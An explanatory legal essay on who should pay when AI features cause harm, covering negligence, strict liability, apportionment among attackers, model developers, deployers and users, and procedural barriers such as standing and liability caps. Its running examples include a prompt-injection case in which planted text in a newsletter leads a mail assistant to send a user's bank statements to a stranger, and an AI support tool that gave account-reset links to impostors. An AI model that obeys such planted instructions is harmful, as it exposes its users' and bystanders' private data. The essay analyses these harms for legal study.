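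The idea extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody inside was careless. Ramakrishnan argues that AI cases need something similar because a few companies hold most of the expertise, and many outside experts used to work for those companies or depend on them for access to models.

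Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction: behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, that violates clear expectations of safety, or that contradicts the developer's own specific intentions. Ana's assistant would probably meet the last two tests, since nobody expects a request for a summary to send bank statements to a stranger, and Postbox didn't intend it. The first test fits less well, because a human secretary who sent the statements after falling for a forged letter would have been foolish but not guilty of theft.

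Ramakrishnan wrote mainly about model developers, but extending *res ipsa loquitur* to deployers would suit the Instagram case. An older form of the doctrine requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this requirement is little help in judging how developers build models, but Meta ran the chatbot, the reset system and the code between them. Sending a reset link to a stranger's address is also the sort of event that usually results from carelessness.

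It is harder to infer carelessness from a successful prompt injection. In Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, attackers sometimes succeeded against even the most robust model. If careful firms also suffer such attacks, one success doesn't show that a firm was careless. Ramakrishnan's milder version allows for this, because Postbox could show the jury its tests and safeguards. The stronger version would make Postbox pay whenever it couldn't prove it had been careful enough, which comes close to liability without fault.

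Yao would define good care more precisely, through a proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard. Roughly, a developer should make an agent check its actions against the limits of its task (constraint verification), show how far people can rely on its output (epistemic transparency), confirm important steps with the user as it works (runtime grounding), and keep records that investigators can use (forensic logging). A court would then use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

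This standard works well for Ana, who authorised only a summary. An assistant that compared "send these statements" with her request, or asked her first, would have stopped before the theft. The standard works less well for the stolen Instagram accounts, where the thief was the user in the conversation, the tool did what he asked, and the log might show no departure from the user's instructions. It would need a step before the other four, in which the firm checks that the person giving instructions has the right to give them. It also offers little to bystanders like Ben, who aren't part of the interaction.

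Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how careful the people behind it were. This is sensible if courts also consider how well the safeguards work. Anthropic's early browser safeguards would have looked adequate in a description of their design, but they stopped very few attacks.

### Would liability without fault work better?

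Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes existing forms of strict liability that might apply to AI. Sellers are liable for injuries from defective products, and firms are liable for harm from unusual activities that remain very dangerous even with reasonable care. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and courts could plausibly extend that rule to AI agents.

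None of these clearly covers a mail assistant today. Ramakrishnan notes that no US state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. According to A&O Shearman, English product liability generally covers AI only when it is built into physical goods, although the Law Commission is reviewing how it treats software. Sending email is not an unusual activity like blasting with dynamite. The UK taskforce rejects holding a firm liable for an AI system as it would be for an employee, because the system isn't a person. Without fault or a contract, the taskforce says, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so Ana would bear it here.

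The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) argues for strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose AI, partly because judges know less than developers about the technology and so may struggle to say how much care is enough. In a negligence case, a court would face this difficulty in deciding whether the filter was worth $3 million. Under strict liability, the firm would make that decision itself, knowing that it would pay for every attack that got through.

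In simple cases, strict liability and negligence encourage the same precautions. Under strict liability, the firm with 100 million accounts would pay $6 million a year without the address check and $1.6 million with it, including $1 million for the check itself, so it would install the check. Under negligence, it would also install the check, but the remaining victims would bear their $600,000 of losses themselves.

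The rules differ more in how many people they lead a firm to expose. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a mail service, that 80 million people keep a default-on feature but only 5 million would turn it on themselves. If each user faces a 1 in 5,000 risk of losing $300 and no cheap fix exists, turning the feature on by default adds $4.5 million in expected losses. Under strict liability the firm would pay those losses, about 6 cents for each of the extra 75 million users. It would make the feature opt-in if it expected to earn less than 6 cents from each of those extra users.

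In principle, a claimant could get a similar result in negligence by arguing that the firm should have taken the precaution of making the feature opt-in. The firm would reply that opt-in deprives 75 million people of a benefit worth 50 cents each, or $37.5 million in total. The claimant would answer that these people never wanted the feature enough to turn it on. A court would have little evidence of what the feature was worth to them.

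Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a firm would pay for all the harm its technology does while collecting only part of the benefit. A model that makes it much easier to send email helps both ordinary people and someone spreading malware. If the developer had to pay for the damage the malware does, it might withhold the feature from everyone. Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil reply that governments should subsidize such benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a subsidy would have to target particular capabilities in particular circumstances, which no legislature is likely to manage.

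This objection is serious for makers of general-purpose models, but weaker for Postbox. Most of the benefit from a mail assistant goes to Postbox's own users, and the firm can charge them for it or profit from keeping them as customers. In the example, each user gains 50 cents, and strict liability would cost the firm at most 6 cents per user. If the firm couldn't earn enough from a feature to cover that cost, the feature probably wasn't worth much to the users it exposed to attack.

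Strict liability would leave some problems unsolved. Ana would still have to prove that the assistant, rather than a stolen password, caused her loss, and a bankrupt start-up couldn't pay her under either rule. Firms might also become more reluctant to look for victims, since a firm would owe money to each one it found, however careful it had been.

A legislature could limit these costs by making firms strictly liable only to people who had not chosen the feature, and leaving those who turned it on to sue in negligence. This would fit Fletcher's concern with one-way risks and give firms a reason to ask first. It would also cover Ben, whom an opt-in switch does not protect. For the firm with the address check, even strict liability to all 100 million account holders would add only $600,000 a year, or 0.6 cents per account.

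## Who answers when attackers, model developers, administrators and users also played a part?

Others besides Postbox could have prevented the theft of Ana's bank statements. A criminal wrote the newsletter. Suppose Postbox rents its model from another company, which didn't train it well enough to ignore strangers' instructions. If the mailbox had been a work account, Ana's employer would have turned the assistant on. Ana herself may have skipped a security setting. Postbox could try to blame any of them for some or all of the theft.

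### The attacker

Judges once tended to treat the last wrongdoer before an injury as its only legal cause, so a thief's crime excused everyone who had made it easier. American law has largely moved away from this. The Restatements are summaries of US common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. They aren't binding, but courts often follow them. Under *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302*, from 1965, an act can be negligent because of what a third person will foreseeably do. Under *Restatement (2d.) § 449*, a crime doesn't excuse the careless party if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a burglary doesn't excuse a locksmith who fitted a faulty lock, because locks are meant to prevent burglary.

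Meta's address check was meant to keep impostors out, so if it failed through carelessness, that failure would still count as a cause of the owner's loss even though an impostor committed the crime. The same reasoning applies when an attacker plants text in Ana's mail. It would not apply if an angry Postbox engineer copied her mail from the company's servers, because the assistant was dangerous in that it would follow strangers' instructions.

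Robert Rabin named this kind of liability in "Enabling Torts" (DePaul Law Review, 1999). The newer Restatement (Third) goes further. Goldberg and Zipursky explain in "Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort" (2009) that three of its sections together treat carelessly enabling a wrong like any other carelessness. The jury then divides the damages among the careless party, the wrongdoer and the victim. These sections concern physical harm, so they apply to stolen mail only by analogy.

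Goldberg and Zipursky think this misdescribes what American courts do. If enabling an attack were enough for liability, a woman who met a date at a bar where her violent ex-boyfriend sometimes drank might have to pay when he attacked the date. Courts have rejected claims against banks that lent bad drivers the money for a car, and against gun makers over shootings. When an owner leaves the keys in a car and a thief runs somebody over, about twice as many states bar a claim against the owner as usually allow one. California allowed one in Hergenrether v. East (1964), as Whelan describes in *Negligence-Stolen Vehicles* (1965).

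Postbox has a weaker defence than most of these car owners, who had no dealings with the pedestrian. It is more like a garage that leaves the keys in a customer's car. Meta's tool did something worse by giving a working reset link to whoever asked for one.

American landlords have a duty of roughly this kind. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) describes Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue (1970), in which a landlord knew of a series of assaults in a building's common areas but had stopped employing a doorman. A court held the landlord liable when someone assaulted a tenant. Only the landlord could protect those areas, and the tenants had entrusted their safety to it. Users depend on a mail provider in a similar way. But the court tied the duty to crimes the landlord knew were happening, which would help a firm that launched an assistant when prompt injection had mostly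 been shown in laboratories. That defence is weaker now that security firms have found such attacks in real phishing emails.

Musser also objects to making software firms pay only when a hacker is involved. In 2017, Russian-backed hackers hid the NotPetya malware in a Ukrainian company's accounting software, and in 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike released a faulty update. Both incidents shut down computers around the world and caused losses of about $10 billion. Commentators largely agree that CrowdStrike cut corners while the Ukrainian company could hardly have stopped the attack, yet most reform proposals would expose only the Ukrainian company to liability. The objection is fair, because if a bug in Meta's tool, rather than a thief, had locked 20,000 owners out of their accounts, they would have lost much the same thing.

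### A new opening or an old one?

English courts are more reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. In Smith v Littlewoods (1987), a Scottish appeal that English courts follow, a company left an empty cinema unguarded, and intruders started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the company was not liable. People generally have no legal duty to protect others from a third party's wrongdoing, but there are exceptions for those who take on responsibility for the victim or create the danger.

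Two theft cases show how much the defendant's relationship with the victim matters. In Stansbie v Troman (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked. A thief took the client's jewellery, and the decorator had to pay for it. In Topp v London Country Bus (1993), a company left a minibus at a stop with the key in it. A thief drove it away and killed a cyclist, but the company was not liable. Ana is like the decorator's client because she trusted Postbox with her mail. Ben is closer to the cyclist because he is a stranger to the firm.

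Ben would do better to argue that Postbox created the danger. In Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire (2018), police officers arrested a suspected drug dealer on a busy street, and he and the officers knocked over an elderly passer-by in the struggle. The UK Supreme Court held the police liable because their own action had put her in danger. Section 37 of the Restatement (Third) similarly distinguishes people whose conduct helped create a risk from people who merely failed to prevent one.

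A password thief could always have got into Ana's mailbox. If one does, her complaint is that Postbox failed to fix an old weakness, perhaps by not requiring a second login step. But no newsletter could make her mailbox send anything until Postbox launched the assistant. Postbox created this new weakness, and Ben can cite that even though the firm never promised him anything.

The distinction is less clear when a new feature replaces something that was also unsafe. Suppose impostors took over 3,000 accounts a year by tricking a firm's support staff, and take over 2,000 a year by tricking the AI tool that replaced the staff. The firm has introduced a new risk but removed a larger one. Someone who lost an account through the tool could still complain that it lacked an inexpensive check, but it would be less plausible to argue that the firm should have kept the old system.

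Postbox also keeps the opening in place for as long as it runs the assistant. If researchers discover a new way to hide instructions two years after the launch and Postbox doesn't respond, it can't treat that as a mere failure to help.

If a court holds Postbox liable, it must still decide how much of the loss to assign to the thief. Suppose Ana loses $300, and the jury assigns 80% of the blame to the thief and 20% to Postbox. If each owes only its own share and nobody can find the thief, Ana gets $60. Under the Restatement (Third)'s rules on apportionment, a party that carelessly failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must also cover the wrongdoer's share. Postbox would then owe Ana the full $300 and could try to recover $240 from the thief. State laws differ, but the Restatement's rule seems better because, without it, a firm that left out a precaution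 would pay less when the crime it failed to prevent was worse.

### The model developer

The developer can train the model to resist planted text, change how it takes in outside data and test it against skilled attackers. Postbox can't do most of this with a rented model. But Postbox decides which tools the assistant has, whom it can write to and whether it is on by default. The developer may not know that Postbox has connected the model to twelve years of private mail.

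The developer can also change the risk without Postbox doing anything. Mallesons warns that an agent may suddenly behave differently when the underlying model changes, and notes that developers retire some leading models after only a year or two. Because the developer knows when a change is coming and Postbox knows what its assistant does, it would be sensible for the developer to give notice and for Postbox to repeat its tests before switching. If the developer replaces the model without notice, it should bear more of the blame for a new weakness.

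Continuing control also matters in the law on lending cars. As Goldberg and Zipursky explain, American courts may hold owners liable for lending a car to someone they know is a dangerous driver, but usually not for selling or giving that person the car. A lender can still take the car back. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is more like the lender, since it can update the model or cut off a customer, while one that publishes a model for anyone to download is more like the seller. The developer that publishes might still be liable, though, because sellers are liable for faulty brakes, and a model's weakness to planted text may be more like a faulty brake than a bad driver.

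Contracts can move the loss between Postbox and the model's developer. Suppose Postbox has to pay victims $6 million because of a flaw in the model, and its contract caps the developer's liability at $2 million. Postbox recovers $2 million and bears the other $4 million. If it had promised to cover all claims against the developer, it would bear the whole $6 million. Musser reports that software vendors routinely disclaim liability, and that US courts routinely enforce those terms even when the customer had no chance to negotiate.

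Neither clause binds Ana or Ben, who didn't sign the contract. If Ben wins a claim against the developer, the developer must pay him and then seek the money from Postbox. If Postbox is bankrupt by then, the developer bears the loss.

Ana has her own contract with Postbox. Rustad and Koenig complain that companies use such contracts to shift the costs of data theft onto users, and argue for a duty to secure the personal information companies hold. Where courts enforce such terms, Ben could have a better claim than Ana because he never agreed to them. Musser's own proposal would instead treat software development as a profession subject to malpractice claims, but limit those claims to people with a contract or something close to one, so that a single error could not bankrupt a developer. That would probably help Ana, but it would leave Ben without a claim.

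Sometimes a user lets another company's agent work inside her account. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model this arrangement and find that the agent's provider invests too little in safety when some of the harm falls on the platform or on third parties. But if the platform can block any agent, users and providers invest too little in useful ones. Zhang and Xu suggest protecting an agent's access only if it meets standards that outsiders can verify, such as clear authorisation from the user and records for auditors. Their simulations are illustrative, not estimates from real disputes. For Ben, the model implies that an agent's provider has little financial reason to protect him unless it has to pay for his losses.

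### The employer that turned it on

An administrator can't retrain the model, but can decide which folders it reads. Employees usually can't do either. They also can't keep all their personal information out of the system, because the employer may require a sick note or bank details for payroll.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered a similar situation in Dittman v. UPMC (2018). Hackers had stolen personal and financial data on about 62,000 current and former employees of a medical centre. The employees said their employer had required them to provide the data and then stored it without adequate security. The court let their negligence claim proceed. It held that the employer had taken on a duty of reasonable care by collecting and storing the data in that way, and that the hackers' crime did not remove that duty.

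By the same reasoning, an employer that wants an assistant to search its personnel files should first remove outdated permissions and block the assistant's access to medical and disciplinary records. It should also tell staff what the assistant can read, so they can at least move private messages elsewhere. If an employer has read Microsoft's advice to share only information it could tolerate having exposed, and connects the personnel files anyway, it would find it hard to say it had no warning.

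Reasonable care would depend on the employer. A dentist with four staff can't test Copilot for hidden flaws and has to rely on Microsoft for that, but can keep Copilot out of a folder of sick notes. If the dentist leaves the folder open to Copilot and a flaw in the product leaks it, both the dentist and Microsoft have contributed to the loss. The dentist's share of the responsibility should be small if Copilot's settings made the folder hard to exclude.

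### The user without a second login step

In California, people are liable for injuries their carelessness causes, except to the extent that victims carelessly brought the injury on themselves, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Meta could argue that users were careless not to turn on two-factor authentication, which was free and would have stopped every takeover Meta counted.

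The English seat belt case Froom v Butcher (1976) is a helpful precedent. The Court of Appeal said that damages should normally fall by 25% if wearing a belt would have prevented the injury altogether, and by 15% if it would have made the injury much less severe. Cars had belts at the time, but the law did not yet require people to wear them. With the same 25% reduction, an Instagram owner who lost $300 would recover $225.

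However, drivers in 1976 knew about car crashes, and the danger had not changed since they last decided whether to wear a belt. An Instagram owner who turned down two-factor authentication in 2019 accepted the risk that someone would guess or steal the password. Meta later added a tool that strangers could use to replace even a strong, secret password. In its launch post, Meta did not tell owners to reconsider their choice.

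Intel's fix for a flaw in some of its processors could slow them by up to half. Musser asks whether an owner who refuses such a patch should lose some or all of the claim if a hacker then exploits the flaw. That owner at least knows of a specific flaw and has a reason to refuse the fix, whereas the Instagram owner knew of no new flaw.

A standard 25% deduction for every victim would cut what Meta owes for its own mistake by a quarter. Meta could have required the second step before its tool reset a password, and locked-out owners who had not set it up could have used another route. A court should therefore not reduce an owner's compensation merely because they had left an optional setting off. A deduction would be fairer if Meta had told owners about the new reset route, explained the extra danger and made the protection easy to turn on, and an owner had ignored all of this. Even then, Meta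 would first have to show that it had taken reasonable care with the address check.

### Blaming the AI

A firm might also say that nobody is to blame because the system acted by itself. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a "responsibility gap" in criminal law. Users, developers and deployers all lack full control over an AI agent, and a court can't punish the agent. The gap is narrower in negligence, where a claimant can criticise the decision to give such a system a tool for sending messages.

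The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing as a defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone. They may still raise other defences, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that another person or company was at fault.

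California's Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. It cited the Air Canada case, in which the airline called its chatbot a "separate legal entity" but still had to pay a passenger $812.02. The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill, AB 316, would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) notes that amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence defendants could still present.

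The statute therefore rules out one defence but leaves most of the dispute unresolved. Postbox could not argue that its assistant had sent the bank statements autonomously, but it could still blame the criminal who planted the text or the developer who trained the model. Meta blamed a bug in ordinary code, which isn't an autonomy defence. Ana and Ben would still have to prove every element of their claims. The statute's wording may even cover Ana, since she "used" the assistant. If Ben sued her over his test results, she couldn't blame the assistant's autonomy, but she could argue that she had no reason to expect the leak.

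### Who could have avoided the loss most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should try to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. When several parties could be made to pay, one way he proposed to do this is to place the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Like a firm under strict liability, that party then has a reason to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of prevention and act accordingly.

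The attacker could prevent the loss without spending anything, by not stealing. But *Tort Law and Criminal Behavior (Guns)* points out that some criminals break the law despite the threat of punishment and lawsuits. Liability therefore has to fall on someone who will respond to it.

The table compares the missing address check with a prompt-injection flaw in a rented model. The costs are invented, and each flaw would cause each affected deployer $6 million in losses a year.

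| Party | Missing address check | Prompt-injection flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Can't fix code that belongs to the deployer | $20 million a year for better training, which halves the losses at every deployer |
| Deployer | $1 million a year to prevent 90% of the losses | $0.4 million a year for a click before any message to a new recipient, which halves its own losses |
| Users | About $83 million to set up two-factor authentication | Would have to give up the assistant or empty their mailboxes |

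The $83 million cost to users assumes that 100 million people each spend five minutes setting up two-factor authentication and that their time is worth $10 an hour. Two-factor authentication may be worth having anyway because it would also prevent other thefts, but it is a very expensive way to make up for one missing check. The deployer can clearly prevent the resulting loss most cheaply.

The cheapest avoider of prompt injection depends on how many deployers use the model. Adding the click would cost ten deployers $4 million in total, far less than the developer's $20 million. It would cost 200 deployers $80 million, making the developer the cheapest avoider. The costs are equal at 50 deployers. The principle would therefore make a different company pay depending on the number of deployers, even if Postbox's product were the same.

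Making only one company pay can also mean that a worthwhile precaution isn't taken. Suppose there are 200 deployers and the two measures work independently. Once the developer has halved the losses, each deployer still loses $3 million a year, and a click costing $0.4 million would save half of that, so the developer and the deployers should all act. A contract could require this, but small deployers may have to accept the developer's standard terms. A negligence rule that judges each company by the precautions it failed to take would give them all a reason to act, if courts can estimate the costs well enough.

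Calabresi also wanted the law to spread losses so that they did not all fall on a few people. A firm with 100 million accounts can spread a loss at a few cents per account. But courts have not fully adopted his approach. *Judges as Tort Law Un-makers* (1999) describes how the California Supreme Court essentially abandoned such thinking after the mid-1980s.

A more basic objection is that someone can be in a position to prevent a loss cheaply without being at fault for it. Goldberg and Zipursky mention lawsuits against phone makers by people hit by drivers who were using their phones. The makers could perhaps have put a hands-free kit in every box, but courts rejected the claims. One court wrote, "It is the driver's responsibility to drive with due care."

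The principle can also seem to blame victims. Ben could have avoided his loss at no cost by telephoning Ana with his test results, but he did nothing wrong by emailing them. Calabresi's defenders can answer that nobody knew beforehand whose email a thief would steal, so the real burden of this precaution is everyone giving up email for private matters. That answer protects Ben because the precaution is burdensome, rather than because he was entitled to send the email.

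Asking who could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost doesn't help settle a dispute between the two companies. Suppose 200 companies deploy the model, and its developer publishes honest test results and warns them all not to let the assistant write to new recipients unless the user clicks to approve. Postbox reads the warning and ignores it. The developer may still be the company that could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost, but Postbox treated Ana carelessly. If the developer had to pay for her loss, the next deployer would have less reason to follow the warning.

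## What stands in the way of a court claim by exposed users?

Even if Postbox was careless, a judge might dismiss Ana's lawsuit before hearing any evidence about what the firm did. Several legal rules can end or narrow a claim this early, and they are hardest on people who were exposed to an attack but haven't yet lost anything.

### Thele v. Google

The two plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google*, the lawsuit over Gemini in Gmail, failed to get past the first of these rules. They said Google had turned Gemini on for all users without asking. Their claims included violations of California's privacy and computer-fraud statutes and the federal Stored Communications Act, according to the lawyer Wen on the blog Inside Class Actions. They alleged that Gemini tracked their private communications and "could have" picked up financial, medical and employment details.

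A claimant in a US federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete injury. Users who sued Google over Gemini described what it could do with their mail, not anything it had done. Google replied that they had not alleged "that any specific communication of theirs was ever accessed", according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026, noting that the users had seen no sign of Gemini using their data, such as targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions.

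The users also asked for an injunction, a court order that would make Google change its conduct. Wise held that they lacked standing for that too, partly because they could "eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature".

The judge gave the plaintiffs 21 days to file a new complaint. MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported in August that they now accuse Google of secretly enabling Gemini to scan private emails, messages and video chats. To do better than they did with the first complaint, the plaintiffs will probably have to describe something Gemini did with their own mail, which is hard to find out from outside the company.

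The case was about privacy, and the reported claims did not involve an attacker or careless security. Wise therefore did not decide whether a default-on assistant creates an unreasonable risk, or even whether Google had changed the setting. She is also one trial judge, and other judges may disagree with her. But her reasoning would make a pure security claim difficult. If the chance that Gemini might read someone's mail is not an injury, the chance that a stranger might someday hijack Gemini to read it is even less likely to count as one.

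Her remark about disabling the feature would not apply to an Instagram account owner, who had no way to disable Meta's support tool, or to Ben, who can't change any setting in Ana's mailbox. Both would still have to show a real and immediate threat.

The remark is open to challenge even for users who can turn the setting off. These plaintiffs alleged that Google had already overridden it once, so turning it off might not keep it off. In Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let a shopper seek an injunction over wipes that she said were falsely sold as flushable, even though she already knew about the problem, because she couldn't rely on the label in future. The people who most need an injunction have never heard of the Gemini setting, and anyone who knows enough about Gemini to sue can also find it.

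### Exposed but not yet harmed

In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because the government might intercept their calls with foreign contacts. The US Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the challengers could not gain standing to sue by spending money to avoid harm that might never happen.

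TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) is closer to exposed users' situation. A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The 1,853 people whose reports it had sent to businesses could sue. The other 6,332 could not claim damages, because the agency had not sent their flagged reports to any business. The Court compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. It accepted that someone facing an imminent and substantial risk might still seek an injunction.

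For the firm with 100 million accounts, this means only the 20,000 people who lose an account each year have standing to claim damages.

The law is less clear when thieves have taken someone's data but not yet used it. The best guide is the Northern District of California's *Bass v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), which also involved a feature that exposed people who hadn't used it. Facebook's "View As" let users see how their profile looked to someone else. Under certain conditions, it also revealed a digital key to that person's account. In 2018 hackers used these keys to collect personal information on 29 million people.

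Judge William Alsup held that one of them, Stephen Adkins, had standing. The hackers had made a deliberate effort to gather personal data, and Adkins could never change his date of birth or home town. He had also spent time dealing with the consequences. But this ruling came two years before TransUnion, and a firm could now argue that a risk of identity theft supports an injunction at most. Adkins would then have to base any claim for damages on his lost time.

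State courts don't have to follow the federal rule on standing, so some exposed users could sue there instead. This would help more with claims under a privacy statute that sets a fixed payment than with negligence claims, which require actual harm in any court.

### Losing only money

In negligence cases, courts compensate people much more readily for injuries than for lost money. Under the economic loss rule, someone who carelessly causes another person to lose money generally isn't liable in negligence unless they also injured that person or damaged their property. One reason is that a single careless act can cost an enormous number of people money. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court refused in 2019 to let local businesses recover the income they lost when residents moved out. Another reason is that judges want people who have a contract to rely on its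 terms.

Dittman v. UPMC, the case about the hacked medical centre, is a leading authority for victims. The employees said criminals had used their data to file false tax returns. Their loss was purely financial, and the lower courts held that the economic loss rule barred their claim. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the rule depends on the source of the duty, not the kind of loss. If the duty comes only from a contract, the victim must sue on the contract. But the medical centre's duty to protect the data it had collected existed independently of any contract, so the employees could sue in negligence for their financial losses.

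That reasoning would help Ana, whose mail Postbox collects and stores. But the employees had to hand over their data to keep their jobs, whereas Postbox could say Ana chose to keep her mail there. The decision also binds only Pennsylvania's courts. In California, Alsup avoided the rule on a different ground, holding that Adkins's lost time was not a purely economic loss.

In *Adkins v. Facebook, Inc.* (November 2019), Judge Alsup of the Northern District of California held that a risk of identity theft was enough for standing to sue but did not count as damage in negligence. He therefore refused to let Adkins claim the cost of future credit monitoring on behalf of all the American victims. Adkins had never paid for such monitoring himself, and Alsup wrote that he could have won on this point if he had. Adkins had also spent about 1.8 hours on the breach, which his expert valued at between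 $32.50 and $36.30.

Alsup did let Adkins seek an order for better security on behalf of current users whose data the hackers had taken. Facebook argued that it had already fixed the bug, but he found that the company's repeated losses of private data created a long-term need for supervision. Instagram account owners could make a similar argument if Meta prepared to relaunch its support tool.

Ben would have more trouble than the others. He may not lose any money if a stranger reads his test results, and negligence law usually doesn't compensate distress by itself. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to financial and emotional injury when an AI model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. This might not help Ben either, because an assistant that follows a planted instruction behaves more like an employee who has been tricked than a thief.

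### Was it this feature?

William Bass sued alongside Adkins, but Alsup dismissed Bass's claim because he couldn't connect himself to the breach. Facebook had told Adkins that hackers took his information, but Bass didn't say he had received any such notice. He pointed out that Facebook had logged him out, that callers had pretended to be his relatives, and that he was getting spam and fake friend requests. But Facebook had logged out about 90 million accounts as a precaution, the calls had started too early to be linked to the breach, and nearly everyone gets spam.

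This was harsh on Bass if he was a victim, but he probably wasn't. The hackers took data from 29 million of Facebook's 2.2 billion users, or about 1.3%. If receiving spam were enough to bring a claim, almost any user could have sued.

The Instagram owners in Meta's count should find this step fairly easy, since they can use Meta's own notice. A victim of prompt injection may have no comparable evidence. Ana's password still works, and the newsletter looks harmless. If a criminal later uses her bank details, she can't tell whether they came from Postbox's assistant or from a breach elsewhere. Postbox's logs might show which, but courts usually order a firm to hand over such records only after the claim has survived a motion to dismiss.

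### What users agreed to

In 2018 Facebook's terms capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the past year, whichever was more. Judge Alsup enforced the clause against the contract claims, "perhaps regrettably", because its wording was clear and nobody has to join Facebook. He let the negligence claim continue because California courts read such clauses narrowly and this one didn't mention negligence.

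By 2024 Facebook's liability clause did mention negligence. The version quoted in the complaint in *Isgur v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* excludes many kinds of loss under any legal theory, "including negligence", and keeps the $100 cap. If the same cap applied to all 20,225 Instagram accounts, Meta would owe at most about $2 million, a third of the $6.1 million their owners would have lost at $300 each. The owners could argue that the clause is too unfair to enforce. Contracts that excuse fraud or wilful injury are also unenforceable under California law.

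A firm can reasonably say that it couldn't offer a free service if it had to cover every user's losses. But the liability cap applies equally to a rare, unavoidable attack and to a bug that one test would have found.

The *Isgur* case shows that a user can also struggle to find a promise the firm has broken. Hackers took over Sara Isgur's Facebook account in June 2023 and changed its email address and phone number. She says she reported the theft through her partner's account, wrote to Meta's headquarters and never got an answer. Her complaint relied on promises such as Meta's statement that it works hard to maintain security.

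On 26 January 2026 Judge William Orrick rejected Meta's argument that its terms ruled out the case. He wrote that they did not "definitively preclude" any of the claims, according to MLex's *Claims Meta illegally failed to help hacked Facebook users given weight* (2026). He still dismissed the complaint because the users had not identified a promise in the terms that Meta had broken, but he allowed them to amend it, Bloomberg Law reported. A promise to work hard doesn't guarantee that an account will stay safe.

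The users then turned to the licence they give Meta to use what they post. Their theory appears to be that they can end this licence by deleting their posts, but can't do so while a hacker has locked them out. Meta answered that its terms contain no such guarantee (MLex, 2026, *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions*). At a hearing in July, Orrick indicated that the claims would probably go forward (Yuan, 2026, *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward*). That would be a real advance for people locked out of hacked accounts, but the theory is about Meta's use of their posts and hardly addresses how carefully Meta must protect them.

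Many companies' terms also require private arbitration and forbid class actions, in which one claimant sues for a whole group. Facebook's terms instead sent disputes like Isgur's to courts in California. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in tax on a phone advertised as free. The US Supreme Court held that states could not refuse to enforce an arbitration clause just because it banned class claims. AT&T's clause was fairly generous, since it promised at least $7,500 to a customer who won more in arbitration than the company's last offer. But Justice Breyer, dissenting, doubted that any rational lawyer would take a case worth $30.22.

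None of these terms should bind Ben, a bystander, and other bystanders are already suing over AI features. Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data* describes a lawsuit on behalf of people who walked past Google's home security cameras. Account holders have a weaker case because a court may treat signing up as consent. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that a judge dismissed a recent claim about voice data for that reason.

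### Section 230

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why a social network usually isn't liable for a user's libellous post. Section 230 is a poor defence to a claim about a missing address check, because Meta's own system sent the reset links and the victims aren't complaining about anything anyone published.

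Postbox has a better argument against Ana, which is that she blames it for failing to filter a newsletter written by a stranger. Ana would answer that she'd have no complaint if Postbox had only shown her the newsletter, but its own assistant sent out her bank statements. Lemmon v. Snap (2021) supports her. The parents of two young people killed in a high-speed car crash had sued over an app feature that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the suit continue because the parents were complaining about the app's design rather than anything a user had posted.

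In Wozniak v. YouTube (2024), however, a California appeals court held that Section 230 barred a claim that YouTube should have had better security. Scammers had hijacked popular YouTube channels to show fake bitcoin offers, and the people suing had been harmed by those videos. A channel owner who sued over the loss of the channel would have a better chance, since that harm doesn't depend on what the scammers showed.

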